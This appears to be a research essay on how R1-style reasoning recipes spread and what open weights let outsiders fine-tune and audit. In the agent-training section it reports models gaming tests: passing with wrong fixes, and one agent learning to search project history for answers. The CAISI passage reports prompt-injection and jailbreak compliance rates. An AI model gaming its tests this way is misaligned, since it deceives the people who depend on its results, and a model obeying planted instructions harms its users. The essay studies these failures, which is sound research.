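Alibaba's Qwen team had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before DeepSeek released R1. Willison (2024) described it in *QwQ* on November 27, 2024, less than three months after OpenAI announced o1, and called it clearly inspired by OpenAI's work. Its weights were open under the Apache 2.0 license, so other groups could already have trained small models on its reasoning traces. It was a weaker teacher model than R1, though, scoring 50.0% on AIME 2024 in Kimi k1.5's comparison.

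Alibaba did not publish a recipe for QwQ. ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) noted that the model was released without a research paper. The model card, Qwen's *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024), refers readers to a blog post and to a technical report on the older Qwen2 models. QwQ therefore shows that a well-equipped company could make partial progress on its own, but it gave universities little help in doing the same.

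Kimi k1.5 is a closer parallel. The blogger morluto dates its release to January 20, the same day as R1's, and the *Kimi k1.5* paper appeared online two days later. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, about as well as R1 and o1. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* presented the two Chinese models together as followers of o1.

The methods are strikingly similar:

| | DeepSeek | Kimi k1.5 |
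|---|---|---|
| Reward for a checkable answer | 1 if correct, 0 if not, plus a format reward | 1 if correct, 0 if not, with a length reward added later |
| Comparison | Other answers to the same question | Other answers to the same question |
| Value model | None | None |
| Step-by-step reward model or tree search | Tried and abandoned | None |
| Reference copy | Replaced every 400 steps | Replaced at every iteration |
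| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | None for R1-Zero; thousands of traces for R1 | A small set of checked traces |

Using the symbols from GRPO, the Kimi Team's formula changes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\;-\;\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta(\log \rho_i)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $G$ answers, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that increases the probability of answer $o_i$ fastest. The first term makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The second term keeps the model close to the version that generated the answers, and $\tau$ controls the strength of this constraint.

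Unlike GRPO, this formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards or by the length of the answer. Liu and colleagues removed those two divisions from GRPO in March, but a formula without them was already available in the Kimi report two days after R1's release.

The Kimi Team also had its own reason for dropping the value model. It wanted the model it was training to learn from the whole process of making a mistake, noticing it and recovering. An accurate value model would mark down the mistaken step because it made success less likely, so the team rewarded only the final answer.

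The Kimi Team published more detail than DeepSeek about how to choose problems, which had taken the replicators a lot of trial and error. It had a model attempt each problem ten times and measured difficulty by the success rate. It also had a model guess each answer without any reasoning, and threw out the problem if any of eight guesses was right. Training began with easier problems and later favored those the model often failed.

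If DeepSeek had not published its recipe, a competent team would still have had a good one that same week from Kimi k1.5. That recipe would have lacked the R1-Zero result, in which a base model is trained by reinforcement learning without any examples, because Kimi k1.5 learned from example traces first. Most of the March projects copied that part of DeepSeek's work. Somebody would probably have tried it anyway, since it amounts to leaving out a step. My best guess is that this would have taken weeks or a few months, but there is no way to test that.

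The delay would have been longer if every developer had kept its method secret. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each built a reasoning model within about four months of o1's announcement, so large companies could evidently work out much of the method themselves, but university groups would have had to infer the method from finished models. The case that publishing saved time is therefore stronger for the general practice than for any single report.

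### Know-how, computing power and data

For small models, know-how was the constraint. TinyZero's run cost less than $30, and Liu and colleagues trained their 7B model in 216 GPU-hours. Many laboratories could have afforded either run in 2024, but they lacked a method and the confidence that it would work.

For larger models, researchers try to separate know-how from computing power statistically. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ for each of 179 models. They then related the score to the amount of computation used in training, $F$:

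$$C = k \log F + b$$

The number $k$ measures how much extra computation helps, and $b$ measures how well a developer uses it. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. Ho and colleagues estimate $\Delta b$ at 0.297 and $k$ at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6 a year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. The team could estimate $k$ from only three families of Llama models, and the newest family alone would give a yearly factor of 20. Also, $b$ covers everything except the amount of computation, including better training data, so a high estimate doesn't show that ideas a developer could write down in a paper caused the progress.

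MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the least computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including post-training. This rate is more relevant to followers, but the estimate is sensitive to models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of computation for what they could do and so make their successors look very efficient.

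These rates imply how long a developer with less computing power would take to match a leader, if it could use every improvement as soon as someone made it:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | With a tenth of the leader's computation | With a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 15 months | 26 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 17 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 11 months |

Secrecy adds to these delays, because a follower can't use an improvement it doesn't know about. A published recipe removes that extra delay but not the one caused by having fewer chips.

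Evidence from inside the closed laboratories also points to the importance of post-training. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared models' capabilities with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from a Chinese technology news site, reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
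|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than both but still scores below o1. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of o1's lead, and outsiders learned how to do that kind of training from R1's recipe. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so a post-training recipe probably covers less of what separates the best models in late 2026.

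Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. That is less than many outsiders had assumed, and it suggests that leaders owe their position to more than scale. Computing power still matters, though, because reinforcement learning now requires so much of it. Beam's took four weeks on about 10,500 chips. The same number of GPU-hours would take more than a year on the 768 chips Hugging Face had for Open-R1, and those chips are slower, so Hugging Face could not repeat Beam's training even with a complete account of it.

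Acquiring know-how also takes computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in their forecasts that spending on computation contributes to better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, but lists computation for experiments among the inputs needed to develop them. A recipe is valuable partly because it spares readers many failed experiments.

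### Did the leading laboratories gain?

OpenAI had o1 four months before R1 came out, so it already knew that reinforcement learning worked. It and other closed laboratories may have borrowed details from DeepSeek, such as the loose clipping or the regular replacement of the reference copy, but they don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after R1. By Kaplan's figures, it had almost the same pretraining loss as its predecessor but scored 140 instead of 133, which fits a gain from reinforcement learning. Anthropic could have read DeepSeek's report in those five weeks, but it could just as easily have been working on the model for months, so the timing doesn't show whether the report helped.

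Borrowing is easier to see among developers that publish. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's report on a later model, describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's. The Ring-Zero team used several of DeepSeek's disclosed settings and a clipping method from MiniMax. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites R1, Kimi k1.5 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, published recipes from three different teams.

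If R1's recipe had helped the leading developers a lot, progress at the frontier should have sped up after January 2025. The research organization Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, nine months before R1. Ho and colleagues found the same date with a similar method. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none, so the finding is tentative. It tests for only one change of pace, so it could have missed a second, smaller one after R1.

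The distance between open and closed models offers another indirect test. If recipes mainly help followers, open models should catch up. Estimates of the gap depend on what researchers measure:

| Estimate | Subject | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 |
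| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 |

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the institute's figure, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the two from September and October.

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from a rule that is generous to open models. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. An open model could count as having caught up even if its estimated score was somewhat lower. Requiring the open model to score higher would lengthen the gap to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models.

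*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. Open models did not catch up with closed ones in the year when R1's recipe spread most widely. Either the leaders benefited from the recipe too, or their unpublished work advanced quickly enough to cancel out what the followers had learned. We can't tell which from the gap alone.

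That leaves the fourth premise unproven. R1's recipe clearly helped followers, but the public evidence doesn't show that it made the most capable models arrive sooner.

### Recipes for training agents

R1's recipe trained a model to give single answers to mathematics and programming problems. In 2026, developers mostly train agents, which work on a task over many turns by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The basic idea still applies, because a program can check whether the finished software works. Together AI reported that 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised one programming agent from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. But it called extending reasoning training to long tasks an open problem.

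Data is a larger obstacle than it was for R1. For example, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 model with more than 50 pages on the architecture and training, but only two paragraphs on the training data.

The OpenThoughts-Agent team ran more than 100 experiments to find out what such data should contain. It compared 95 sources of tasks by collecting 10,000 agent traces for each and fine-tuning the same 8B model on each set. On a sample of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 32.3% when trained on the top-ranked source and 0% when trained on the bottom one. The choice of teacher also mattered. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of five models at the tasks, but its traces were the worst for training the student.

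Raoof and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 traces. Its average over seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%, which is 3.9 points above the best earlier model with open training data, although that earlier model scored much higher on a medical test. The team released the data, the pipeline and the models, so other groups can avoid roughly 16,000 GPU-hours of trial and error, at 160 GPU-hours for each small experiment.

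Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, R1-Zero's most famous feature, barely improved Qwen3-8B. When the team skipped fine-tuning on agent traces, reinforcement learning raised the model's average over three benchmarks only from 2.7% to 3.6%. After some fine-tuning, the same kind of training raised it from 15.1% to 21.7%. Without fine-tuning, the model probably succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. The team tested reinforcement learning only on 8B models and started every experiment from Qwen3, so a larger or different base model might do better.

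In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published a direct test of whether agent recipes transfer. Its researchers chose 160 software tasks that Qwen3.5-4B could solve at least once in four attempts, then trained the model on those tasks hundreds of times. With a sound recipe and this much repetition, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them, since it could already solve each one before training.

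They adapted two public recipes to this model and set of tasks. Both reached a success rate of about 70%, but neither sustained it. One collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. The other fell from 70% to 36% within two updates and then recovered.

Snowflake traced the failures to details that a description of the algorithm would leave out. When the model wrote a malformed command, the software around the agent often gave it a hint and let it continue. If the attempt then succeeded, training rewarded the malformed command along with the rest of the attempt. Ending the attempt at the first such error raised the success rate to 74.5%, but the rate later collapsed. Checking the model's raw text, before the software could repair it, kept the rate at around 80%.

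The remaining problems were in the computing system. The program that generated answers stored part of the model's state less precisely than the program that updated the weights, so the two computed different probabilities for the same tokens. Ring-Zero had the same kind of mismatch. Snowflake also found that some attempts continued from calculations made with outdated weights, and that one of six servers had 186 requests while the others had eight. After all these problems were fixed, the model's success rate on the tasks reached about 96% and stayed there.

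The finished recipe, Arctic-SWE, raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%, using one machine with eight GPUs and an existing public dataset of 3,606 tasks. This is strong evidence that engineering details had been limiting the model's performance. However, Snowflake tested only two earlier recipes and adapted them itself, and the developers of those recipes might have got better results.

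Penalizing long answers, a popular technique used in both DAPO and Kimi k1.5, turned out to be harmful. In Snowflake's full training run, length penalties produced a higher early peak, but the score then fell from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates.

The rewards were unreliable too. Snowflake took 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, from three public datasets, and had an agent try to write plausible but wrong fixes for them. For 5,351 of the tasks (30%), a wrong fix passed the tests. One task was to rename a piece of code, and an agent could pass all 20 tests by adding the new name as an alias for the old one. In another run, the agent learned to look up the answer in the project's saved history. The share of attempts that searched the history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

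Agent recipes are still useful to outsiders despite these faults. Mercor (2026), which sells expert-written training data, reports that it used SkyRL, a public training system, to reproduce gains from a private one, and extended them to a model with 397 billion parameters. One of the recipes that failed in Snowflake's test was also built on SkyRL, so the public software can support a successful run if the team gets the details right. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a running log kept by the developer yichuan-w, records attempts to repeat such work, with the hardware, data and outcome of each.

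A written recipe like DeepSeek's January report would therefore save outsiders less time in training agents than it did in training models for mathematics. They also need the tasks, tests and training software, which are the parts developers most often keep private.

### More research, and less time to prepare

People who accept that recipes spread capabilities faster still disagree about whether that is good. The benefits are easiest to see among small teams. Snowflake could test and repair recipes because other developers had released them, and a university group can now start from Snowflake's results. Outsiders found many of the errors in R1's published method, such as the length bias in GRPO, because they had the formula.

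Faster diffusion also increases competition. Cloutier and colleagues describe customers in 2026 choosing among open and closed models that can do much of the same work. A company that dislikes one supplier's price or terms can switch to another or run an open model itself.

The main drawback is that defenders have less time. A new capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. Once an open model has the same capability, nobody can do that for every user. According to the 2026 estimates, the gap between the two is about four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Software companies can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools.

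In an October 2026 experiment by Epoch AI, the open model GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. If open models had gained this ability sooner, browser developers would have had less time to change how they publish fixes.

This concern applies more strongly to weights than to recipes. Attackers can use a downloaded model at once, whereas using a recipe requires chips, data and a skilled team. But a recipe can help many developers produce the next dangerous model, and it remains useful after any particular set of weights is out of date. Raoof and colleagues expect their release to help academic and independent researchers, but warn that the same skills could serve people who want to act on computer systems without permission.

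Publishing a recipe reduces the time available to prepare for new abilities, by an amount that depends on how soon others would have found the method. R1's report probably reduced it little, since Kimi k1.5 appeared the same week and the new abilities were mostly in mathematics and programming contests. Publishing a tested set of training environments for breaking into computer networks would reduce it more, because outsiders would need far longer to build the environments themselves and could immediately use the resulting model to do harm.

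## What outsiders can fine-tune and audit

Most people who download a model want to adapt it to their own work or check how it behaves, rather than build its successor. What they can do depends on which parts the developer has released.

The least open kind of access is an interface, through which outsiders send text to a model on the developer's machines and get text back. A developer can also release the weights, the weights and the recipe, or the weights, the recipe and the data. The table shows the least open kind of access that lets an outsider answer each question, and whether R1's release was enough.

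| Question | Least release needed | Enough for R1? |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model answer my questions today? | Interface | Yes |
| Does the answer leave out something in the reasoning? | Interface that shows the whole trace | Yes |
| Will I get the same results from the same version next year? | Weights | Yes |
| How does the model behave without the developer's filters? | Weights | Yes |
| What happens inside the model when it gives a certain answer? | Weights | Yes |
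| Can I retrain it by any method I like? | Weights | Yes |
| Does the published method produce a similar model? | Weights and recipe | Partly |
| At which stage of training did a behavior appear? | Weights and recipe, with a checkpoint from each stage | No |
| Were the test questions in the training data? | Weights, recipe and data | No |
| Did another company's model write some of the training text? | Weights, recipe and data, with records of the data's origin | No |
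| Would a behavior disappear if the developer had left out certain examples? | Weights, recipe and data | No |

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through the interface, but they choose the method and can reject a customer's data. Outsiders who have access may also lack the resources to use it. Answering the last question, for example, requires retraining at least part of the model.

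### Adapting a model

Weights are enough for fine-tuning because training can start from any set of weights and doesn't require the original training data.

Changing every weight in a model the size of R1 is expensive. Common training software keeps about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or nearly 11 terabytes for 671 billion weights. A popular alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

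$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. $B$ has $d$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, $W$ contains 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The user trains only $A$ and $B$, and can share them as a small file that others can add to the public weights.

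A recipe and checkpoints let users change a model earlier in its training. The nonprofit Ai2 argues that many useful changes, such as teaching a model a specialized field, work better at that stage than at the end. In December 2025, it resumed the reinforcement learning of its larger Olmo 3 reasoning model from where it had stopped, and applied the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter chat model to a 32-billion-parameter model. Outsiders could have done the same with Ai2's files. With R1, they can start only from V3-Base or the finished model.

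A user who has the data can also repeat a training stage with some examples removed or replaced, rather than having to train a learned behavior out of the finished model.

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new examples don't exercise, because the same weights serve many purposes and training only measures success on those examples. A common remedy is to mix in some of the original training data. Users who have only the weights can have the model generate substitute examples before fine-tuning it, but they have to guess which abilities need protecting.

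### R1 1776, a retrained R1

R1 avoids many political questions about China or gives scripted answers to them. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer them. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, built a classifier to recognize questions about them and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then trained R1 on uncensored answers to those prompts. Perplexity needed R1's weights and permission to change them, but not DeepSeek's recipe or data.

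According to Perplexity's model card for R1 1776, human annotators and AI judges examined the model's responses to more than 1,000 sensitive questions to see how often it evaded them or gave a sanitized answer. Perplexity also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and reports that R1 1776 did about as well as R1.

Outside researchers confirmed that Perplexity's retrained model, R1 1776, no longer had R1's censorship, but they found problems that Perplexity's tests had not shown. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 1776 answered all of them. For 600 of the questions, the researchers compared its answers with ones they had obtained from the original R1 by prompting alone. Two AI judges rated the answers for accuracy. OpenAI's o3 favored the original R1 in 62.5% of cases,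 and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

With 600 questions, chance alone would rarely move a judge's result more than 4 points from 50%, so the judges did prefer R1's answers. They may have been responding to style as well as accuracy, and both judges are OpenAI models with blind spots of their own. Still, Perplexity advertised the model as accurate, and its mathematics and reasoning benchmarks could not have revealed mistakes about Chinese dissidents.

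The second problem appeared when Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in two formats. One stored each weight in 16 bits, and the other was quantized, meaning that the weights were rounded to 8 bits each to save memory. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics, and the 16-bit model refused none of them.

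Rounding could have this effect if the retraining had changed many weights only slightly. Eight bits allow 256 values, so if the weights range from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.008 apart. A weight that changed by 0.003 will often round to the same value as the original weight, and the old behavior may return. The experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

The difference affected customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the unrounded model but was serving the rounded one. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service and saw no refusals, which is consistent with Rager and colleagues' result if Naseh's team ran its test after the fix.

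Outsiders could find both problems without Perplexity's data, but they can't easily explain the factual errors. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company did not disclose where its replacement answers and reasoning came from. R1 1776 therefore has open weights but a partly secret recipe, as does R1, the model it was built on.

### Testing how a model behaves

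Auditors can study what a model does (an audit of behavior) or why it does it (an audit of origin). Anyone with access to a model can begin an audit of behavior. The most extensive public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the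 American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims as the American models.

R1's own test scores held up better. A later CAISI table lists R1 at 72.6% on GPQA Diamond, about a point above the 71.5% DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's tests than in the company's own. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro seemed about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public set of contest mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

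An evaluator can be biased. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek report, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models while an independent index shows a steady one. V4 Pro's weights are public, so skeptics can repeat the tests that use public questions, but not PortBench, which CAISI keeps private to stop developers from training on it.

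Two assessments from July 2026 show how much open weights help an evaluator. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers instead of using the developer's interface. It chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers, which avoids the mistake Perplexity had made. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. CAISI could then run the tests it wanted in mathematics, science, programming, hacking and resistance to attack. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, so not all Chinese models share the weakness it had found in DeepSeek's.

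Two weeks later, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than for other models.

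An audit's results can be delayed even when the auditors have access to the model. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. By contrast, the Kimi K3 assessment came out seven days after the model's release.

The results of a behavioral test also depend heavily on how the auditor asks the questions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions for R1, it censored 99.6% of them in Chinese and 61% in Farsi. It showed no censorship when they asked it to summarize or translate articles on the same subjects.

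Counting refusals would also have missed most of R1's censorship. In 97.3% of Naseh and colleagues' cases, R1 gave a stock answer favorable to China instead of declining. Outside auditors have another way to catch this censorship, which is to compare the reasoning trace with the final answer, but they can do so only if the developer shows the trace. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) made this comparison for DeepSeek and found 72 topics, 11.1% of the total, on which the trace contained keywords from the question and the answer contained none.

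A test covers only the behavior the auditor thought to look for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Rager and colleagues tried to find refusals nobody had predicted. Their program gets a model to name subjects it might refuse, tests each subject with six requests, and uses the confirmed subjects to search for more.

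To measure how much their method misses, Rager and colleagues tested it on Ai2's Tulu 3, whose forbidden topics are known because the model comes with its safety training data. The method found 30 of the 36 topics in those data, while asking the model directly found 28. On the distilled R1 model, the method found many political topics that direct questions did not reveal. But DeepSeek's data are private, so nobody knows how many topics the method missed.

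### Finding out why

Rager and colleagues say their method can't show whether a developer deliberately trained a model to refuse a topic or the model generalized from something else. An auditor needs the training data to determine that.

R1's censorship shows how far someone can get without the data. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune R1 in its third stage and to make the six distilled models. When Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 questions to the distilled models, none censored more than 0.3% of them. DeepSeek's V3 chat model censored 13.4%. (R1 had censored all of them, because that was how the researchers chose the questions.)

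A model can learn to censor from few examples. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on three reasoning tests changed little. As a side effect, it also began to answer some unrelated science questions without any reasoning. If R1's 800,000 samples had contained a large share of censored answers, the distilled models would probably have learned to censor too. R1 may therefore have learned most of its censorship in the final stage, when DeepSeek trained it with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

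That is only an inference, because a small number of censored samples could have affected V3-Base more than the Qwen and Llama models. Rager and colleagues, using different questions, also found that the distilled 70B model did refuse questions on a wide range of political topics. Dev3, the checkpoint DeepSeek saved just before the final stage, would provide a direct test, but DeepSeek has not released it. If Dev3 answered the questions that R1 censors, the final stage would be responsible for the censorship.

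With a fully open model, an auditor can also inspect the text the model learned from. Ai2's OlmoTrace takes an answer from an Olmo model, finds long passages that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds because its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search, which takes about 42 steps for a text of four trillion tokens.

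If an Olmo model makes a false claim about a historical figure, OlmoTrace may find the same wording on a web page. If the model refuses to answer a question, the tool may find the refusal in safety examples that Ai2 added. Ai2 says users can trace the reasoning of its Olmo 3 models back to data and training decisions in this way. No outsider can run such a search for R1 1776's error about Qin Yongmin.

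But finding a matching document in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from it. The model may have learned the claim from a document that worded it differently, which an exact search would miss. Common phrases also match thousands of pages. A general habit, such as rechecking a calculation, may come from millions of examples, none of which matters much alone. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the data and train again, as Ai2 did when it compared two early versions of Olmo 3 trained on different amounts of reasoning text.

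### Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

Soon after R1's release, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Three US government agencies repeated the accusation in 2026. If it were true, the published recipe would omit important training data, and R1's scores would partly result from distillation.

Scientific American reports that DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues write that they did not intentionally include synthetic text from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of training the base model.

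DeepSeek concedes that the web pages used to train V3-Base included answers from OpenAI's models, so the dispute is about whether it collected more of them on purpose. The denial that Scientific American reports covers only reasoning examples, but nearly a quarter of R1's fine-tuning samples were of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions.

Nobody could settle the matter by examining R1's weights, even though anyone could download them. Training makes a huge number of small changes to the same weights and keeps no record of which text caused which change. An auditor could look for indirect signs, such as the model introducing itself as ChatGPT or giving an unusually high probability to passages that OpenAI's models had written. But because of those web pages, an auditor would expect these signs even if DeepSeek is telling the truth.

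The accusation that DeepSeek trained on o1's reasoning traces is less likely to be true because OpenAI kept those traces hidden. DeepSeek could not simply have bought them, though it could have bought o1's finished solutions.

Publishing R1's fine-tuning data would help an auditor work out where the data came from, but perhaps not enough. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem look much alike whoever wrote them, so the auditor would also need records of how DeepSeek produced each sample. The auditor would then have to trust that DeepSeek had published the data it really used, or fine-tune V3-Base on that data and see whether a similar model came out. OpenAI's customer logs are another kind of evidence, but they could only show that someone had collected its models' outputs, which doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained on them.

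Lewis Tunstall, the Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. But he took other laboratories' replications as a sign that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. He thought it fairly clear that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". Huan Sun of Ohio State University called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

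Tunstall's argument removes one reason to suspect that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO matched DeepSeek's 32B trial by rewarding correct answers. That made it much harder to claim, as a skeptic could in January 2025, that such a small company must have copied from OpenAI to catch up with o1. Ring-Zero later strengthened the argument by beating R1-Zero's score with a larger model.

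DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI's outputs even if it didn't need them. The replications also don't fully show that it didn't need them, because Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO started from Qwen2.5, and Ring-Zero started from Ant's base model. Outsiders can't search the training data of either base model, and both may have learned from text by OpenAI's models, just as V3-Base may have.

The replications also provide no evidence about the origin of the conversation and writing samples that DeepSeek used to turn R1 into an assistant.

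I think DeepSeek's account of the reasoning training is probably true, because the method works for others and o1's reasoning traces were hidden, but this is a judgment about plausibility. For Olmo 3, an outsider could search the training data for text from OpenAI's models and count what they found.

### How many people need the data?

One objection to full openness is that hardly anyone uses it. Publishing trillions of training tokens takes work and exposes a developer to copyright claims, and most users only want a model they can run and adapt.

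Their choices support the objection. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), found that 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 started from Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Alibaba's Qwen, whose training data are private, had become the most downloaded model family. R1 1776's page lists it as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of R1. The people who made these models evidently didn't need the original training data.

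This evidence is indirect because it counts the models people adapted, not the questions they tried to answer. Someone who picks Qwen over Olmo may want the stronger model. The figures also don't show how many researchers use Ai2's data, or how many would have used DeepSeek's.

One team's audit can help everyone who uses the model, so the number of teams doing audits is also a poor measure of their value. Much of what researchers know about reinforcement learning on base models comes from a few experiments with open data. Ai2 could remove problems that overlapped with its training data before it tested random rewards. Rager and colleagues could measure what their search missed only because Tulu 3's safety data were public.

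A better objection is that findings from an audit of Olmo 3 may not apply to Qwen and DeepSeek models, which far more people use. Full openness will help auditors more if fully open models become popular or if developers of popular models disclose more. A developer that can't publish its training data could let a few outside auditors search it privately. For R1, those auditors could look for test problems, censored answers and text from OpenAI's models, though the public would have to trust their findings without being able to check them.

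## Whether an open model or recipe can be restricted

DeepSeek can't take back R1's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them again and nobody can find and delete every copy. Outside researchers can therefore study the model for as long as they like, but DeepSeek also can't stop anyone from misusing it.

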